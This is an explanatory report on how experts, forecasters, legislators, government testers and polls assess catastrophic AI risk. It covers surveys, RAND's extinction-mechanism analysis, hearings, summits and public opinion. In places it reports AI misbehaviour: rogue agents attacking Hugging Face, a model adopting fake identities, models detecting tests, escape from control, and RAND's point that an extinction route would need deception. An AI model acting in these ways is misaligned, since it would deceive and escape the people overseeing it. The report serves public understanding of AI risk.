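| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |

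The two surveys' response rates aren't directly comparable, because O'Donovan and colleagues include people who started their survey but gave up. They analysed answers from about 4 percent of the people they invited, and Grace uses that figure when she compares the surveys.

### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find from the six venues, and its invitation doesn't mention risk. Each respondent gets one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. One asks about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, another limits the question to the next hundred years, and the third limits it to cases where people can't control advanced AI systems.

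Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. Across the three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Respondents were also split over policy, with 34 percent thinking faster AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years and 34 percent choosing slower development.

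Critics often suspect that worried people are more likely to answer these surveys. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts looks separately at 2023 respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median answer was also 5 percent. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence about researchers who ignored the invitation because they consider such forecasts worthless. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since these surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented as well, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

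It is hard to show that the numbers mean much, because they depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, the median estimate was 10 percent for extinction caused by losing control of AI, but 5 percent for extinction caused by AI in general, even though the general question includes loss of control. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency was in the group's results and not in any one person's answers. Wording also affects predicted dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give even odds that every occupation would be automated until 2098.

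An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger gap. People who saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X" gave answers nearly a million times lower than answers given as percentages. So some people who write "5 percent" may just mean "unlikely". Grace doubts that this explains her results, because someone who means one in a million and wants a round number would write 0 or 1. She also points out that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. She thinks the answers are rough estimates and uses them mainly to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which they do even if every individual number is badly wrong.

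Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism. Averaging answers can indeed hide that one respondent is imagining an engineered plague and another a slow loss of political control.

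### Asking what worries people most

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think this treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI and related subjects to a preprint server, and 3,718 answered the open question about their greatest worry. One researcher sorted most of the answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk, at 3.4 percent, came up less often than hype, at 5.1 percent.

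*Nature* reported the figure as 3 percent in April 2026. A blog then ran the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The headline is wrong because respondents could name only one worry, so the survey shows how many researchers worry about the apocalypse more than anything else.

Suppose a researcher is sure that AI will fill elections with false stories, and also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will eventually end humanity. She would answer 10 percent in a survey on the probability of extinction, but may well write "misinformation" in a survey on what worries her most. If a hundred researchers gave these same answers, the median in the first survey would be 10 percent, yet nobody would have named existential risk in the second.

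In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one.

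Still, the 3 percent figure is a reason to be cautious about taking the 10 percent literally. Someone who believed there was a one-in-ten chance of losing everything would have a strong reason to name it as their greatest worry. Either many respondents are not firmly committed to their probability estimates, or they worry more about harms that are close and certain.

The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted "alignment and control" (4 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) as separate categories. Adding them would raise the share to at most 8.4 percent, because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about control. Some answers about malicious use may also have been about engineered diseases,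 which would be a catastrophic but not an existential risk.

Surveys that offer a short list of answers can produce very different figures from those that ask an open question. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers to pick the biggest AI risk of the next ten years, and 20.4 percent chose misaligned systems while 37.9 percent chose misuse by people, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, and the summer's break-ins may have changed some minds, but people are also more likely to pick misalignment from a list than to write it in themselves.

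Field's survey helps explain why researchers disagree, though 111 people are too few to show how common each view is. His respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to resist shutdown. The least concerned respondents knew least about such ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who hear them, or perhaps people who find the subject implausible don't read about it. A survey taken at a single time can't show which explanation is right.

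### How bad, and according to whom

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this vagueness by defining each event with numbers. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth survey of its expert panel. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the estimate for 2050 was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. The panel's figure for an "AI disaster" can therefore be quoted as anything from 1 to 62 percent, depending on which event is meant and how fast AI is assumed to progress.

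The panel's answers by scenario also show where some of the disagreement comes from. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Two experts who agree on how dangerous each scenario would be can still give very different overall estimates if they disagree about how likely each scenario is.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported much higher probabilities. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single large hurricane can cause losses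 of that size. The institute's panel was asked about a catastrophe that kills some 800 million people, and put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one.

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk, asked a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question beforehand, gave an average answer of about 50 percent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent. People who go to a talk or conference on extinction are likely to be worried about it already. The same is likely true of the current and former AI company staff whom the nonprofit Palisade Research recently interviewed on video. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník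 velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one interviewee put the chance of extinction at about half, and that Palisade says its sample isn't representative.

### A tournament in persuasion

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, discussion should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October and brought together specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology with "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events unusually well over short periods. The institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams and wrote down their reasons. They could win prizes for persuasive arguments as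 well as accurate forecasts.

| Median estimate for AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | 3% | 0.38% |

After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical. But staying longer doesn't by itself resolve the disagreement, since most superforecasters stayed and their views changed little.

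Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, but the institute has scored some of the early ones. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, which weakens the case for preferring their low estimates of AI risk. But across all the questions the institute could score, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the participants who feared extinction most were no better at short-term forecasts than the rest. Accuracy over three years is also limited evidence of accuracy over the rest of the century.

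In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each argument. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would lead to extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

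Much of their dispute was about speed. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and society to have time to adapt, and they wanted strong evidence before accepting that this century would be so unlike earlier ones. The institute looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. The best it found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected even an answer to that question to close only a small part of the gap. The two sides had heard and mostly understood each other's arguments, but they started from different assumptions about how fast the world changes.

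### RAND looks for a mechanism

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND asked what an AI system would physically have to do to kill everyone. They started from the assumption that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI clearly threatens human extinction, then tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the atmosphere.

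They concluded that nuclear weapons could not kill everyone in the scenarios they analysed, but they couldn't rule out the other two routes, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency that summarises *Nature*'s account. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports a separate finding that safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. The finding about safeguards could change quickly if a government gave AI a part in launch decisions, but the conclusion about extinction would still stand because it depends on what the weapons can do, not on who fires them.

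Disease is also an inefficient way to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of a world population of eight billion would leave 800,000 survivors, many of them in remote places, and an AI system trying to cause extinction would have to find them. Changing the atmosphere would require enormous quantities of gases that trap heat thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. Making them would take factories and years, so people might notice in time to stop it.

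For any of these routes, RAND thought an AI system would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control over important physical systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help or don't notice;
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

People who disagree about the overall probability can still check the items on this list, such as whether a government has connected AI to its nuclear command or whether a factory is producing a dangerous gas. The list also answers van Erven's objection that surveys don't identify a mechanism. But RAND judged whether each route was possible, not how likely it was. It also considered only extinction, so its conclusion about nuclear weapons is little evidence for or against AI Impacts' 10 percent, which includes permanent disempowerment.

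People who fear superintelligence reply that the most dangerous route may be one that nobody has thought of. They usually compare the situation to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. The comparison is fair if AI systems will be as superior to people in the real world as a grandmaster is to a beginner, but sceptics dispute that they will be. Jacob Coxon admitted in September that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Vermeer thinks some predictions of extinction rest on so many unverifiable assumptions that the discussion resembles one about faith. RAND's analysis leaves open how much probability to assign to routes that nobody has listed, and AI researchers have little more evidence about that than anyone else.

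## How governments hear evidence and produce their own

Legislators can make people answer questions in public and under oath, which reporters and survey researchers can't. Governments can also employ specialists to test AI models and commission reviews of the evidence. But in Britain and the United States the testers have needed the companies' permission, and legislators have often not used their powers.

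### Hearings and briefings

| Occasion | Who spoke | Who was absent | What the public can consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearing, 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, the scientist Gary Marcus | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic | Transcript, video, written testimony |
| Closed briefing for Congress, 16 September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra | AI companies, none of which was on the programme; all Republicans but one | What participants told reporters |
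| UN Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, Yoshua Bengio, member states | Google, Meta | Broadcast speeches and a verbatim record |
| New York City Council hearing, 5 October 2026 | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta; former staff; dozens of others | SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company | Sworn testimony in open session |

The 2023 hearing was Altman's first appearance before Congress. The Nation Thailand's *We are facing a perfect storm* (2023) reports that much of it was about jobs, elections and misinformation. Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing AI models, with the ability to manipulate people's beliefs as a possible threshold. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI that could do the most harm to society.

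Extinction came up almost by accident. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered on that subject. Marcus then pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Anyone can compare that statement with his answer in the hearing transcript. The senators got that answer only because they had Marcus, a critic, testify alongside him.

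A senator can also use an open hearing to make a private conversation public. In September 2024 the same subcommittee heard four witnesses with experience inside AI companies. Blumenthal told them that Altman had sat in his office and assured him there would be safeguards (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

The briefing of September 2026 left much less of a record. Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to hear Hinton, Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that it would last an hour. It was not a formal hearing, so nobody took minutes or testified under oath, as the Greek edition of HuffPost noted.

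Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year" to set up safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said researchers who once expected superintelligence in 30 or 50 years now expected it within a few, and that AI was already designing better AI. The public got his conclusion without the discussion, so readers can't tell whether anyone asked him how he arrived at a year, or what he answered.

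A closed session makes sense when a witness has secrets to tell. Cotra may have had unpublished details of the Hugging Face attack, but Hinton and Tegmark had been making their case in public for years. Privacy mainly helped the legislators, who could ask elementary questions without appearing foolish on video. That is a real benefit, but with no sceptics or companies in the room, the speakers were unlikely to face hard questions. The Senate had included companies in September 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then its majority leader, invited Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to the first of a series of closed forums.

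The Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who attended Sanders's briefing. Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a superior species would be worth taking seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. He had his own bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control, and asked the Senate to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. A separate House bill, with a sponsor from each party, would require developers of powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Leaders of both parties had also resumed talks on older proposals, but lawmakers hadn't agreed on a law.

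The UN Security Council session, a week after the briefing, was open but offered little opportunity to test a claim. Speakers at the Council make statements, and nobody cross-examines them. France convened it, and a European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said that the central worry was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war. Amodei asked for four things, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026):

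- agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- better ways to evaluate models and verify compliance;
- international reporting of serious safety incidents.

Delangue gave the most concrete evidence. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports his account of defending Hugging Face with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His example complicates the case for tighter safeguards, since the same restriction can stop both attackers and defenders.

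The UN Security Council's records are most useful for finding out what governments commit themselves to. They contain the full speeches, as in the *9821st meeting* (2024), a session on AI chaired by the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken. In 2026 the US representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that it should share good practice and not build a global regulatory scheme. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer cooperation and gave development and security equal weight.

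The Council heard much less from the engineers behind China's models. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say* reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited to make statements, but that DeepSeek's founder did not plan to attend. The heads of leading Chinese developers have rarely said in public whether they think AI could deceive people or escape control. Chinese state media dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". The developers' silence is poor evidence of what they believe, because speaking up could harm them.

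Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear before it only after she threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city issued a subpoena. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, but the other three companies sent policy staff, which limited what the council could learn. When a member raised a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that she had played no part in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

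Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk in the worst case. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Dwyer answered that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer had some reason to avoid a number, since survey estimates depend so much on wording. But if even 1 percent is too much, OpenAI still needs some kind of estimate to show that the risk is lower. Dwyer also said under oath that companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control, which gives outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to.

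Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off the September debate, told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this "could end in human extinction". He did not say how likely extinction was. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely. When Menin asked how to balance safety against competition with China, Turner answered that American companies might be building an adversary of their own.

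The council was considering bills to require third-party approval of AI systems used in the city, create a city-operated "kill switch", and give whistleblowers a share of fines. A city has little control over how a California company trains its models, but the sworn testimony it collects can help legislators elsewhere who have more power and are less inclined to call witnesses.

### Who prepares the questions

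Members of Congress usually rely on staff to suggest witnesses, draft questions and summarise documents for hearings. Congress has had less technical advice of its own since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Outside groups provide some of this expertise by paying for fellows, specialists who work temporarily in congressional offices.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the best-known fellowship on AI. Coefficient Giving provided much of its early funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's fellows were working in federal departments and for congressional committees central to AI legislation. Critics objected that a donor who feared human extinction from AI was paying people who would help shape the law. They thought the fellows would shift attention from bias and privacy to licensing rules that might benefit OpenAI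 and Anthropic, which had ties to the donor.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors don't choose fellows or placements, and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. That December, Politico reported that another group of congressional AI fellows had industry support, from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Removing all the fellows would leave legislators more dependent on lobbyists, who also offer free expertise.

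As with donor-funded reporters, the main risk is that most candidates share one set of concerns. It is hard to show that this has changed any decision. By autumn 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, described its members as busy with other things even as reports of rogue agents accumulated. If fellows have had an effect, they are more likely to have changed which dangers senators ask about than how senators vote.

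### Government testers

In 2023 Britain set up a body to test advanced AI, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so companies give it access by agreement, often before release. They sometimes provide a version without the usual safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone removed them. The institute doesn't certify models as safe, and a company can release one whatever the testers find.

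In early 2024 the institute said it would publish only selected results, leaving out material that was commercially sensitive or important to national security. It also keeps many details of its tests confidential, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names, such as Red and Purple. Simple tricks had got round the safeguards of every model it tried them on, but the institute did not say which companies had made the models. It has since criticised models whose makers it names. Irwin mentions one report in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities". So the institute has published some findings that are awkward for companies, even though it relies on them for access.

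Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release, and tested some of them jointly with the British. In September 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of models from DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company publishes its models' weights for anyone to run. The American testers could therefore write most freely about a foreign competitor. Their findings may well be right, but an equally blunt report on an American company that could withdraw its cooperation would be a better test of their independence.

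With voluntary access, governments could start testing without waiting years for a law, and engineers may speak more openly to a tester who can't fine them. The European Union made access compulsory instead. Under the AI Act's timetable, its AI Office has had the power since August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose model and penalise a company that refuses. Either system can miss models that companies never release, such as the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack.

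Elections can also change what government testers do. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that June his administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The testing agencies in Britain and the United States both survived a change of governing party. Defenders of the American changes can argue that voters are entitled to a different policy, but researchers who need comparable tests over many years still have a problem.

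### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Test results cover one model at a time. The governments at the first AI summit, in November 2023, agreed to support a shared scientific report on what researchers know about AI risks in general, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025.

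Independent specialists write the chapters. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. Outside reviewers, including some from companies and civil society, also comment. The writers can reject a government's comments, and Bengio has the final say. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. This makes the summary slow to produce and cautious, but also hard for a government to disown. Bengio's report is quicker to produce and its writers have more freedom, so governments have less of a stake in its conclusions.

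The 2025 International AI Safety Report had 96 expert contributors and made no policy recommendations. It reported that some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, others think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may impose useless rules if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. A finance minister can cite the report without relying on a campaigning group, although most reviews of a contested subject would have to include similar findings.

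The International AI Safety Report has been slow to reflect new developments, even though governments do not have to approve it line by line. The first edition covered evidence up to early December 2024. Within weeks OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them. Two shorter updates followed in late 2025, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. That edition warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to interpret. The United States declined to back it, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts.

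Bengio's role as chair is another reason to read the report with care. He signed both open letters of 2023 and told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Someone who thinks that overblown can fairly ask whether his views affect the report's emphasis. The other contributors and reviewers limit his influence, and the passage on loss of control doesn't read like a campaigner's summary. But the British institute also provides the report's secretariat, so the two aren't fully separate sources.

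The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after an advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres proposed one. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the panel as part of a larger UN effort to assess the technology and consider possible curbs. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. According to a UN transcript, the panel had a preliminary report ready before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

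A government that had no part in Bengio's first report can therefore get an assessment from a body it helped to appoint. The panel is less useful as a check on his conclusions, because he co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so it can't properly study the diplomat's question about algorithms starting a war. That leaves the question to the Security Council, which has no scientists of its own. At the Council's AI debate in September 2025, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" that could threaten humanity if misused as a weapon, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. After the debate, the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, remarked that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams.

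### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to address catastrophic risk. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release.

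The Seoul summit in May 2024 covered innovation and inclusion as well as catastrophic risk, but the promises became more specific. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each company could set its own level, and no government could penalise a company for exceeding it. Many of the safety frameworks that companies publish today follow from these promises.

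France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and investment took up much more of it than of earlier summits. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement didn't address global governance and national security enough. The *International AI Safety Report* had come out less than two weeks earlier, so the lack of a scientific summary can't explain why the leaders said so little about catastrophe.

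India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on access to AI and its benefits for development. One of its seven working groups dealt with safety. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. Kratsios told the summit that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI.

As with the open letters, more participants signed when signing committed them to less. The later summits weren't failures for that reason, since India had good reason to think that most of the world's people were more worried about missing out on AI's benefits than about superintelligence, and a meeting about extinction alone would have left them little to discuss. But a country that wanted binding rules on dangerous models had fewer partners in New Delhi than it might have expected at Bletchley Park. Switzerland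 is due to hold the next summit in 2027. Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in the same year.

Catastrophic risk returned to high-level diplomacy in September 2026, after that summer's break-ins, but outside the summits.

### An accord and a line to Beijing

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which many still call xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. KSAT describes it as largely letting the companies police themselves.

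The accord resembles the commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, which included outside testing. External auditors would help if they can choose what to inspect and publish what they find. If the companies appoint them and keep their reports private, Congress and the public will learn little more than they already do from system cards. Supporters can reply that the accord took effect at once, while bills in Congress have stalled, and that breaking a promise made beside the president will hurt a company politically. How much it hurts depends on the president, who had told the UN a week earlier that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in".

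The United States and China had little earlier agreement on AI to build on. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which bears directly on one of the routes RAND examined. At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The Americans also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

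The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Trump and Xi were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, and another meeting was likely in Miami in December. Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, and that they would keep competing.

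Hotlines between rivals have worked before. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A government knows when it has launched a missile, but the American government can warn Beijing about an escaped AI system only if the company responsible has noticed the escape and reported it. OpenAI didn't know for a week that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

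## What citizens believe and how they take part

Legislators who want to know what citizens think about AI mostly look at polls, which can seem to disagree because they measure different things. In 2026, 27 percent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (belief), 73 percent of adults were concerned that it could threaten human survival (worry), and 6 percent of voters counted AI among their two most important issues (salience). Policy preference, or what people want done, is different again, since a large majority can favour a rule that hardly anyone bases their vote on.

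### Belief without salience

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27 percent expected AI to end humanity, and 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25 percent expected extinction but left AI out of their top two issues, which means about 2 percent expected extinction and also named AI. On these rounded figures, most of the voters who named AI as a top issue did not expect it to end humanity, so they were probably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

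Voters who don't choose AI as a top issue may still care about it. Someone who can pick only two issues may leave out a third that matters a great deal to them. People may also see no point in voting on a danger they can't affect. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), fears driverless trucks and thinks of the *Terminator* films, but says he can do nothing to control how AI develops.

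Many people also see AI as riskier for society than for themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (2026). They found that 48.6 percent thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1 percent thought it would be for themselves.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

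Jain expects public opinion to shift quickly if the danger from AI stops being theoretical. He compares the issue to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

### What the worry is about

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults that the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Because the question asked about a potential threat, someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could honestly say they were concerned.

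Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The question forced a choice, so the two thirds who didn't choose autonomous agents may still worry about them. A YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, asked about each fear separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

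According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent of respondents to an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent), many jobs being lost (65 percent), and people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 percent). Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND most fears something close to that loss of decision-making ability.

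Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, by 40 percent to 24.

### How wording changes the answer

The best evidence on how wording affects answers is from 2023, when several pollsters asked similar questions within a few months. When YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, 17 percent said very likely and 27 percent somewhat likely. In April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, asked 2,444 adults the question with time limits. Only 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty.

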